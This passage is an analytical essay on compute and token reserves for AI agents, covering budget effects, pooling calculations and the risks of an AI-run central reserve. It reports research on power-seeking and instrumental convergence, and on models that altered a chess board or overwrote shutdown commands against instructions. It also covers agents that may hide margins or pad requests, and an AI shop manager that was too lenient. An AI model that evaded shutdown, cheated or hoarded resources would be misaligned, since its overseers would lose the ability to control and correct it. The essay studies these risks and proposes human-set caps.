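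The gain from additional reasoning usually shrinks as the reasoning gets longer. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) cut off models' reasoning at different points between 0 and 28,000 tokens, then had them write their answers. For most models, accuracy rose sharply over the first few thousand tokens and then began to level off. On harder programming tasks, four models, including Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, often kept improving with larger budgets, but more reasoning lowered accuracy for some combinations of model and task.

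A user should therefore compare the cost of extra tokens with the value of better answers. In the auctions, tokens cost about a cent or less per decision, and even the least valuable auction offered an expected profit of $1.75, so a tight cap made no sense.

In web research, it can be harder to tell whether extra spending is worthwhile. Liu and colleagues built a second agent that keeps starting new attempts until its tool budget runs out. It answered 24.6% of the research questions correctly at about $1.10 each, compared with 12.6% at about 10 cents for the standard agent. Each additional correct answer cost around $8. Whether that is worth paying depends on the value of the answer, which is much higher for a lawyer looking for a precedent than for someone settling a pub quiz. A version that stopped at the first answer it had verified got 18.7% right, so some of the spending after that point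 clearly helped.

### A test that would settle it

An experimenter could measure the Parkinson effect in models directly. She would first run a few hundred tasks without a budget to find out how many tokens they normally need. She would then run each task several more times and draw lots to decide which budget the model sees, for example one, two or four times the 99th percentile of normal use. All runs would have the same hard cap, far above the largest budget, so that cut-offs couldn't create a difference. For each run, she would fit

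tokens used = usual use for this task + β × budget shown + random variation.

The slope β is the fraction of an increase in the token budget that the model uses. It is 0 if the model ignores the increase and 1 if it uses all of it. A positive β counts as a Parkinson effect only if accuracy stays the same, because a gain in accuracy would mean the extra tokens were useful.

The published results allow a rough calculation of β, although none of them comes from this design.

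| Test | Increase in budget | Increase in use | β | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inference for Reasoning Models*, stated target | 256 to 1,024 tokens | 433 to 735 | 0.39 | Flat |
| Li and colleagues, L1 on school mathematics | 512 to 3,600 tokens | 569 to 634 | 0.02 | 72.9% to 74.4% |
| Liu and colleagues, research, no running count | 50 to 100 searches | 13.95 to 14.24 | 0.006 | 12.4% to 12.6% |
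| Liu and colleagues, customer service, running count | 30 to 50 calls | 6.66 to 6.82 | 0.008 | 61.4% to 63.2% |
| Liu and colleagues, coding, running count | 50 to 70 calls | 45.7 to 55.1 | 0.47 | 55.4% to 70.0% |

The highest value is for coding, but the agent also completed many more repairs, so this isn't a Parkinson effect. Only the first row has both a large slope and flat accuracy, and it comes from a small model on easy problems. Nobody appears to have published a randomised test on the leading models of 2026.

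The wording of the budget should vary too, with some runs showing only the balance and others adding an instruction to make good use of it. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) offers another useful variation, in which some prompts give the number of tool calls left and others make the model work it out from the price and the calls already made. The experimenter should also calculate β separately for tasks the model never solves, because a positive slope there may only mean that the model kept trying.

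Detecting a change in token use can take far fewer runs than detecting a change in accuracy. Suppose two budgets differ by 50,000 tokens and use varies between runs of the same task with a standard deviation of 5,000. About 390 runs with each budget would give an 80% chance of detecting a β of 0.02. If the model solves 80% of the tasks, it would take about 6,300 runs with each budget to have the same chance of detecting a two-percentage-point change in accuracy, or fewer if the model tends to solve the same tasks every time.

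The answer matters a lot for anyone who follows Anthropic's advice on setting budgets. Suppose a task takes 30,000 tokens on average and 100,000 at the 99th percentile. If the model used 39% of the 70,000 spare tokens, its consumption would nearly double. If it used 1%, its consumption would rise by about 2%, and the main drawback of the local margin would be that nobody else could use the spare tokens in the meantime.

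## How pooling would change the total held by AI units

One agent's spare tokens don't help another agent that has run out, so a company with many agents may hold far more compute than the agents need as a group. A central reserve can reduce the total, but only if the agents' needs rarely peak at the same time and the agents give up their individual margins.

### A hundred units

Suppose a company runs 100 AI units. Each unit's weekly need for compute is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10 GPU-hours (a GPU is the kind of chip that runs most AI models). To have enough compute in 95% of weeks, each unit holds 1.645 × 10 = 16.45 GPU-hours above its expected need. Together the units hold a margin of 1,645 GPU-hours.

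If the company pools these margins, the reserve it needs depends on ρ, the correlation between any two units' needs. The formula used earlier for warehouses gives a standard deviation for the total need of 100 GPU-hours if ρ = 0, 554 if ρ = 0.3 and 896 if ρ = 0.8. Multiplying the standard deviation by 1.645 gives the size of the pool.

Some units may also keep a hidden margin. Let *h* be the share of its old margin that each unit secretly keeps. If the planner sizes the pool as though the units kept nothing, the total margin is

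pool + *h* × 1,645.

Pooling raises the total once *h* exceeds 1 − pool / 1,645.

| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate margins | 1,645 | 1,645 | 1,645 |
| Pool, nothing hidden | 165 | 911 | 1,473 |
| Total if units keep a quarter | 576 | 1,323 | 1,884 |
| Total if units keep half | 987 | 1,734 | 2,295 |
| Share hidden at which pooling stops helping | 90% | 45% | 10% |

If ρ = 0.3 and units keep half of their old margins hidden, the company's records show the total falling from 1,645 to 911, but the true total rises to 1,734.

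With this many units, even a slight correlation raises the reserve the pool needs. If ρ is 0.05, too small to notice by comparing two units, the pool has to hold 401 GPU-hours instead of 165. A planner who holds 165 when ρ is really 0.3 has enough in only 62% of weeks.

### What the calculation leaves out

The table counts only margins. If each unit also holds its expected need of 50 GPU-hours at the start of the week, the company holds a total of 6,645 GPU-hours with separate margins and 5,165 with a pool at ρ = 0. Pooling therefore reduces the total by 22%, compared with 90% for the margins alone. At ρ = 0.8, it reduces the total by less than 3%.

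Like the five teams' reserve, the pool is large enough only if units hand back what they don't use. Otherwise it has to hold about 500 GPU-hours even at ρ = 0, and pooling stops helping once units hide 70% of their old margins. Hidden margins do some good in this case, because a unit that has one asks the centre for less. If every unit secretly keeps half of its old margin, the pool can shrink by about 330 GPU-hours, to about 170, but the units are then hiding 822.

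The pool also protects better against shortages, as it did for the nine warehouses. With separate margins, five of the 100 units run short in an average week.

AI agents' costs are probably less regular than a normal distribution implies. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on each of 500 software repairs. The most expensive run of a task typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, but in extreme cases it used 30 times as many. Costs also had a long right tail across tasks, which tends to make pooling less effective.

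### Do AI units need compute at the same time?

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how closely AI agents' compute needs rise and fall together. Most of the related evidence concerns their mistakes, which can affect demand because agents often retry after failing. If a software update causes errors in 100 copies of the same model, all of them may start retrying on the same morning.

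Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models from different developers to forecast 568 events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for people. The 0.77 is weaker evidence of similarity between the models than it looks, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome (1 or 0) is the same for every model. If two models gave random forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.2, unrelated to each other or to events, and half of the events happened, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86.

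A better test is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used this measure and found more agreement among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes grow more similar as models become more capable. A company that buys models from several developers may therefore get less variety than it expects.

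Still, two agents with identical weaknesses can need extra compute in different weeks if they work on different tasks. These studies test every model on the same questions, so they can't provide a value for ρ.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) came closer to testing demand itself. In the last round of the experiment, nine copies of a model each had one job to send to one of two servers. Server A could complete six jobs and server B two. A shared record showed that A, which had been out of order, was working again. With four of the five models, the copies sent nearly every job to A, so the servers finished about six jobs when they could have finished eight.

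The researchers then put a random number in each agent's prompt without saying what it was for. When all nine copies of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol saw the same number, 17 of 24 groups sent every job to A and the other seven sent most of theirs to B. The correlation between the choices of two agents in the same group, calculated from these counts, was about 0.8. When each agent saw a different number, about the same share of jobs went to A overall, but the groups finished 7.25 jobs on average instead of 5.12. Using different numbers also helped a Gemini model but made little or no difference to two others.

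So shared information alone can make agents act almost in step. However, every agent had exactly one job, so the experiment measured where agents sent their demand, not how much compute they needed.

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, had three or four agents decide each round whether to request a share of a limited resource. Demand exceeded supply in 72.5% of rounds with larger models and 53.8% with smaller ones. If the agents had requested at random, at a rate matched to capacity, it would have done so in 26% to 31% of rounds. Mori and Johnson attribute this to similar reasoning about a shared history, but independent agents that request too often would produce the same result. If three such agents each request two thirds of the time and the system can serve only one, demand exceeds supply in 74% of rounds.

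The units' needs can also rise together because of the work they do. If all 100 units prepare accounts at the end of the quarter, ρ will be high even if they run on unrelated models. A company can lower ρ by staggering those deadlines or by pooling units with different calendars. It can measure the effect on ρ from the units' logged use, just as a firm can replay old orders before it merges its warehouses.

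### Do agents pad their requests?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether language-model agents deliberately ask for more compute than they expect to need. When researchers ask only for an estimate, agents tend to underestimate. Bai and colleagues had eight models each inspect a repair task and predict how many tokens they would use. All eight predicted too few, and the correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39.

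As in the five-task project, underestimates do the most harm when the pool is small. If every unit in the example needs 5 GPU-hours a week more than it predicts, a pool of 165 is almost never enough. The planner can correct this by using past consumption instead of the agents' predictions.

The agents in this experiment had no reason to pad their predictions, because the predictions didn't determine their budgets. An agent could learn to ask for more if it gets whatever it requests and its training rewards it for finishing tasks. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (2026) models a planner who trusts reports from agents that exaggerate to get a larger share. The planner loses most when resources are moderately scarce, because a false report gains an agent little when there is plenty or almost nothing to share.

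Many cloud systems ask users to set a limit on the processors and memory a job may use. A job that exceeds its limit may be slowed down or killed, so operators request more than it needs, and the waste adds up across the whole system, according to the abstract of *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020). The paper describes Google's system, also called Autopilot, which sets the limits automatically using records of past use. By 2020, the jobs Autopilot managed accounted for over 48% of the resources Google used.

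Autopilot takes the decision about how much to reserve away from the person who has a reason to pad it. A company could do the same with AI units, since software can log every token they use. The company could use the logs to find margin that sits idle, but not margin that a unit spends on pointless runs, because that use looks like a genuine need.

### What shared clusters saved

Alibaba's cloud service, which runs hundreds of AI models for customers, had a large idle margin. Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Aegaeon* that the least popular 94% of its models received 1.35% of the requests but occupied 17.7% of the GPUs. These models had dedicated GPUs, which were idle most of the time.

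Sharing a GPU is harder than sharing inventory because only two or three models fit in its memory at once. The system can load models when customers call them, but the savings are limited if it switches only between requests. Suppose requests for each model arrive at random, every 27 seconds on average, and each takes 17 seconds to answer. About 47% of the models are then busy at any moment, so 100 models occupy about 47 GPUs. Aegaeon can pause one model in the middle of an answer and switch to another, which lets up to seven models share a GPU.

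In a trial lasting more than three months, Alibaba cut the number of GPUs needed for a group of models from 1,192 to 213. This 82% saving isn't comparable with the 90% in the table, because the 1,192 GPUs covered expected use as well as slack, and part of the saving came from faster switching. The units in the example can also hold reserves of any size, but an Alibaba model that needs a GPU for a few seconds an hour can't reserve a hundredth of one. Pooling saves most in cases like this, where the smallest possible local margin is much larger than the need.

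*SageServe* (2025) reports a smaller saving. Its system for cloud providers used 25% fewer GPU-hours on a week of real traffic with over 10 million requests. The system pools urgent and non-urgent requests and runs the non-urgent ones on GPUs that have little urgent work, so that the two kinds peak at different times. It also forecasts demand and adjusts the number of running copies of each model, so pooling alone saved less than 25%.

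### Token budgets for staff

Many companies began giving employees individual AI budgets in 2026, after some had encouraged them to use as much AI as possible. IBTimes UK's *Meta Employees Burned $221M in AI Tokens in One Month* describes an internal leaderboard at Meta on which employees competed for titles such as "Token Legend". Some reportedly left agents running for hours just to use up tokens. The $221 million estimate is uncertain, since Thoughtworks' *Does every feature we build with AI need a token budget?* puts the cost at around $900 million. These employees wanted status, so neither a local margin nor a pool would have addressed their motive.

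Uber's central AI budget for 2026 ran out by April. According to Thoughtworks, the share of Uber's 5,000 engineers who used the coding agent Claude Code had grown from 32% to 84% in four months. A reserve sized for independent needs can't absorb a common shock like this, in which many users' needs rise together.

By June, Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' AI use, and Amazon had scrapped its own leaderboard (Constantin, *Tokenminimizing*, 2026). In July, Atlassian introduced "AI wallets" for its staff (Human Resources Director, *Atlassian introduces new 'AI wallets' to employees*, 2026). The table adds cases from Business of GTM's *Salesforce Memo Sets AI Token Budgets of $100 to $1,000* (2026) and Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping*.

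| Company | Limit | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | $100 to $1,000 a month, depending on role | A pilot team spent less than its budget |
| Apple | $200 a day per engineer | None yet |
| Roast, an advertising agency | Allowance per person, higher at busy times | Some staff stopped using AI for repetitive tasks |
| PMG, a media agency | $50 a day per person | Staff who reach it repeatedly get more money or advice on cheaper models |
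| Dept, an agency | Cap per team | Staff think harder about whether they need AI |

The reported effects are mostly managers' impressions, and none of these companies reports comparing individual budgets with shared ones. The Salesforce team did leave some of its budget unspent, though people in a pilot may be unusually careful. Measured use can also fall without any real saving. According to IBTimes UK, SemiAnalysis talked to more than 50 business customers and found that some workers wrote first drafts with Microsoft 365 Copilot because it didn't count against their token budgets.

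A cap limits how much each person can draw, without requiring the company to hold that much as a margin for each of them. If 1,000 engineers may each spend $200 a day but spend $40 on average, the company doesn't need to keep $200,000 ready every day, because it has already pooled the money.

GitHub gives each user on the business plan for Copilot, its coding assistant, $19 of credits a month and pools the credits across the company to reduce what it calls "stranded capacity" (GitHub, 2026). *Usage-based billing for organizations and enterprises* gives an example in which 100 users share 190,000 credits instead of having 1,900 each. Administrators can still set limits for individual users and departments.

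### Less held, more consumed

A shared pot like GitHub's can raise consumption even if everyone behaves as before. Suppose 50 of the 100 users need 900 credits a month and the other 50 could use 2,900. With individual allowances and no extra purchases, the light users consume 45,000 credits and the heavy users 95,000, leaving 50,000 unused. With a pool, the heavy users use those 50,000 too, and consumption rises by 36%. The increase isn't waste if their extra work is worth the credits. If the company would otherwise have bought those credits for the heavy users, consumption stays the same and pooling saves $500 a month.

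Whether a smaller reserve makes up for higher consumption depends on whether unused reserve carries over from week to week. In the hundred-unit example with ρ = 0.3 and nothing hidden, pooling cuts the margin by 734 GPU-hours. Suppose it also makes the units less careful, so that they use 3% more than their expected 5,000 GPU-hours a week, or 150 extra. A company that rents its capacity by the week can't save idle GPU-hours for the next week, so pooling reduces the amount it needs to rent by a net 584 GPU-hours every week. But if the reserve is money and a GPU-hour costs $1, pooling frees $734 only once, and the extra spending of $150 a week uses that up within five weeks.

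Pooling could also lower consumption if the units would otherwise have spent their local margins. One small model used 39% of its spare compute when its token target rose. If the units used the same share, separate margins would add about 640 GPU-hours a week to consumption. Some tests of agents found a share of about 1%, which would add about 16 GPU-hours a week.

Software can also shorten the time each unit holds compute. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, reserves the maximum number of tokens a model call could use just before the call, then releases whatever the call didn't use. If 20 agents each reserve 30,000 tokens but use 6,000, they hold 600,000 in total and use 120,000. The remaining 480,000 are available to others as soon as the calls end, so agents can have a large margin for each call without permanently holding a large reserve.

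The most dangerous draw on a shared reserve may come from a faulty unit. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets, though the catalogue can't show how common they are. A loop that retries a failed step for a few cents each time can cost thousands of dollars if nothing limits the total. Such a fault can drain an open pool for every unit, whereas separate margins with hard limits confine the waste to the faulty unit's own compute.

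The company can prevent this by capping how much each unit can draw. If no unit in the example may take more than 40 GPU-hours above its expected need, a faulty one can use at most a quarter of a pool of 165. The cap is four standard deviations above expected need, so with 100 healthy units it would block a genuine request only about once in six years.

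## Whether a reserve run by an AI reduces or concentrates hoarding

Capping how much each unit can draw protects a company's pool from a faulty unit, but not from a fault in whoever runs the pool. With 100 AI units requesting compute at all hours, the company may want another AI to allocate it. That AI could end hoarding by the units, or it could hoard more compute than any of them.

### One balance instead of a hundred

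An auditor who can check ten balances a week needs ten weeks to check the balances of 100 units, but she can check a central reserve every week. The company can also set a single cap on that reserve and regularly take back anything above it.

Units have less reason to stockpile if they trust the holder. Suppose an idle GPU-hour costs a unit $1 and a missing one costs $19. By Eppen's formula, a unit on its own should have enough compute for 95% of weeks, which requires a margin of 16.45 GPU-hours above its expected need. If a central holder meets 95% of justified requests, a missing GPU-hour costs the unit only 95 cents on average. By the same formula, the unit should then have enough for 49% of weeks. Holding just its expected need is enough for 50%, so it needs no margin.

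If the holder fails half of justified requests, the expected cost is $9.50 and each unit still keeps a margin of 13.1 GPU-hours. With a correlation of 0.3 between units' needs, the pool holds 911 GPU-hours and the units another 1,310, for a total of 2,221, compared with 1,645 before pooling. Pooling raises the total once the holder fails more than about one justified request in six. An AI that answers within seconds could therefore reduce hoarding more than a slow committee does, provided its answers are reliable.

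### What one holder can do

A faulty unit can waste its own margin of 16.45 GPU-hours, but a faulty pool holder can waste 911, or stop any unit by refusing its requests. If every holder, including the pool's, has an independent 1% chance each year of a fault that wastes everything it holds, the expected annual loss is 16 GPU-hours with separate margins and 9 with the pool. But like the single depot in the earlier example, the pool can be lost all at once.

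This argument is weaker if all 100 units run on the same model, because a flaw in that model could waste all 1,645 GPU-hours of separate margin, which is more than the pool contains. *Project Vend*, Anthropic's 2025 report on a shop run by an AI, likewise warned that agents based on similar models might go wrong together. Separate margins protect against a common flaw only if the units' models fail in different ways.

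### Why resources suit almost any goal

Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that some intermediate goals, including acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal, an idea called instrumental convergence. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes the extreme case of an agent that only calculates digits of π but still has reason to acquire unlimited physical resources, because more computers produce more digits.

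*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) formalized part of this argument. Suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on and settle in one of three rooms. Across all the ways to assign four different rewards to these four end states, shutdown gets the highest reward in a quarter of the cases, so staying on is best in the other three quarters. The paper proves that, under certain symmetries, keeping more options open is optimal for at least half the rearrangements of any reward function. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised the minimum to three quarters for a small example like this one.

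They define the power of a state *s* as

power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)],

where the average runs over many possible goals. *V*(*s*) is the largest total reward the agent can obtain from *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward it gets just for being there, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down has a power of 1/2. One that can choose freely among *n* states to stay in has *n*/(*n* + 1). A second option therefore adds 0.17, but a tenth adds less than 0.01. Most goals may favour more options, yet a small cost of keeping them can outweigh the benefit.

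Turner and colleagues' theorems cover optimal behaviour in environments with a finite number of states, and trained models are rarely optimal. The researchers conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that counting rearranged goals is weak evidence of which goals training produces. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a robber's values, but that doesn't show he could easily have had them. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where an agent can count sheep but never leave. The theorem would then imply that most goals favour counting sheep. Either designers can easily fix the problem by adding such states, or the number of available states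 is a poor guide to behaviour.

Thorstad's objection to the counting is convincing, but his evidence about language models is weaker. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give people tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. A model's answer to such a question doesn't establish how it would act after training that rewards results. He is also arguing mainly against the claim that AI agents would disempower humanity, and an AI would need far less ambition than that to keep an oversized compute reserve.

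In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in instrumental convergence but proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options for an agent with unknown goals. An agent content with most outcomes wants to avoid the worst few, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best few. Tarsney argues that the theory predicts most about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and little about agents among many rivals. Within a company, a holder of all the spare compute is closer to near-absolute power than a unit with 1% of it, which is more like an agent among many rivals.

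Turner has since rejected many arguments for AI catastrophe, but in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* he still worries about power and wealth centralised in "opaque non-human decision-making systems" and their owners.

### Hoarding without a wish for power

An AI holder may accumulate too much simply because the company rewards it for avoiding shortages and charges it nothing for idle compute. The leftover cost in Eppen's formula is then zero, so the optimal reserve is large enough to cover every possible need. In the hundred-unit example, a pool of 911 GPU-hours covers 95% of weeks, 1,289 covers 99%, and 1,712 covers 99.9%, which is more than the units held in total when each kept its own reserve.

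People who run reserves have the same incentive to hoard. India's government keeps a central pool of rice and wheat for food rations and bad harvests. The official buffer norm for 1 July is about 41 million tonnes, but in early June 2025 the pool held about 96 million, counting unmilled rice. The government buys grain at guaranteed prices, so its purchases depend more on harvests and farm politics than on the norm. Buying less would anger farmers, and selling the surplus quickly would push down market prices. Limits on rice exports between 2022 and 2024 also kept grain in the country. The norm sets a minimum, but no equally firm maximum requires the government to sell the surplus.

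### Tests that hardly resemble managing a reserve

Most experiments on power-seeking in language models don't measure whether a model builds up resources it doesn't need. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes two tests commonly used instead. In one, models playing chess against a powerful program sometimes altered the board, especially when told they couldn't win by normal play. In the other, models sometimes overwrote a shutdown command partway through a series of maths problems, even when explicitly told not to. These results are worrying for anyone who wants to control an AI that holds a reserve, but neither test involved saving or hoarding.

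*Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) comes closer, with four simulated agents that each have their own power supply and share a battery. Each agent and the battery start with 10, 15 or 30 units of power, depending on the scenario. But the agents need power to survive, so an agent that takes some is responding to the game's central threat. Nobody appears to have published a test in which an agent with an ordinary job and a generous budget quietly accumulates more than the job requires.

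### A manager who usually said yes

The best-documented AI shopkeeper gave too much away instead of hoarding. In 2025 Anthropic let a version of its Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic instructed the model to make a profit and warned it that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Customers still talked it into discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. It offered employees 25% off although nearly all its customers were employees. When someone pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online.

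In its second phase, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) added a managing agent that had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the manager approved 89% of requests for lenient treatment of customers, denying more than a hundred. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, each of which cost the shop all the revenue from a sale. A cap on a reserve therefore has to cover every way money can leave it.

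Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful made them too generous, and thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of the manager. The manager's 89% approval rate doesn't prove that it was too lenient, since some requests may have been justified. But a unit that expects an 89% chance of approval has a very soft budget constraint. An AI holder might also fund a bad project's second year, as in the refinancing game, because it has been trained to be helpful and not because it has calculated that finishing costs less.

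The AI manager and the AI shopkeeper used the same model and had many of the same blind spots. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that US law bans such contracts. Checking prices and delivery times before making an offer helped more than the manager did. Anthropic also kept a human check on purchases. The results may exaggerate how easily today's models would give in to ordinary requests, because the customers were colleagues who enjoyed testing the system and the models date from 2025.

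### Agents with a pool and no holder

Letting agents share a pool without a holder hasn't worked well either. In GovSim, a simulation of shared resources such as a fishery, agents decide how much to take in each of up to 12 rounds. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a version in which the agents can't communicate. The pool holds at most 100 units, and what remains after each harvest doubles, up to that limit. The pool collapses if it falls below 5 units.

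Five agents sharing a pool of 100 units can each take 10 every round, because the remaining 50 double back to 100. If each takes 11, the pool starts the next three rounds at 90, 70 and 30, and the fourth harvest empties it. Each agent then ends up with 39 units instead of the 120 it would have collected over 12 rounds. A holder that limits the total harvest to 50 per round prevents this, however much the agents request.

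*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reports that most groups in the original GovSim study failed to preserve the resource. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), language-model agents exhausted a shared supply of apples within 250 steps, while groups of people sustained a harder version with slower regrowth for 1,000 steps. *Theory of Scene* instructs each agent to maximise its own long-run harvest, so large harvests there aren't evidence of an unprompted urge to acquire resources. A company's reserve also differs from these shared resources because it doesn't grow back faster when units leave more in it.

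Agents can do better if they make enforceable rules. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents proposed laws as computer code and voted on them. The laws could penalise large catches, move resources between agents or expel an agent. When fish were abundant, self-government raised the share of communities that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points, but the advantage disappeared when there wasn't enough for everyone. Information may help too. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents that could see the state of the common resource depleted it more slowly and lied less often. A holder could get a similar benefit by showing the reserve's balance to all units.

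### Four ways to run the reserve

The table compares four arrangements for the hundred units, assuming a correlation of 0.3 and a target of 911 GPU-hours. The entries on misuse are judgements based on the evidence above, not measurements.

| Arrangement | Size of reserve | Chance of misuse | Damage if misused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human holder | Often above 911 if shortages bring more blame than idle compute | Moderate, through favours and pressure | Up to the whole reserve, but usually slowly enough for an auditor to notice |
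| Fixed rule | 911, until needs change | Low for the holder, higher for units that learn to exploit the rule | What the rule lets units draw before someone changes it |
| AI holder under a human-set cap | At most 911 | Moderate, mainly through leniency | Up to 911 before a human refills the reserve, perhaps within minutes |
| AI holder that sets its own target | No fixed limit | Highest, because it can excuse both hoarding and leniency | Everything it has accumulated, with all 100 units affected |

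A fixed rule suits routine work. For example, software could cover any overrun up to 40 GPU-hours and send larger requests to a person. Requesters can't get an exception by arguing for one, but the rule also treats a promising experiment the same as a loop that keeps failing. An AI managing the reserve can use more information, so it may be worth the extra risk for unusual requests, provided someone else controls the cap.

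### The powers to keep from the holder

The power to set the target matters most, because a holder that sets its own target can justify any reserve by asking for more protection. People should set the target, and they should count the cost of idle compute as well as the cost of shortages. They should also enforce the cap on the reserve in software that the holder can't change. In the second phase of Project Vend, an employee persuaded the AI shopkeeper, without evidence, that colleagues had voted for a particular name for the managing agent. The shopkeeper then announced that another employee had become the shop's actual chief executive, and Anthropic had to intervene.

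If the holder can keep its surplus, the reserve can grow far beyond even a sensible target. Suppose the reserve is money, each GPU-hour costs $1, and the company gives the holder $911 every week. The units need about $210 on average, which leaves about $700. A holder that keeps this surplus accumulates roughly $36,000 in a year, 40 times its $911 target. The company can avoid this by adding only enough each week to bring the balance back to $911.

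An AI that runs a reserve also shouldn't approve its own draws. It uses compute to examine requests, and if it can charge that compute to the reserve without asking, it can spend $5 deciding whether to release $3. It needs a separate operating budget with a hard limit, and someone else should approve any increase. A second AI based on the same model would be a poor approver because the two may make the same mistakes, as the shopkeeper and its manager did with the onions.
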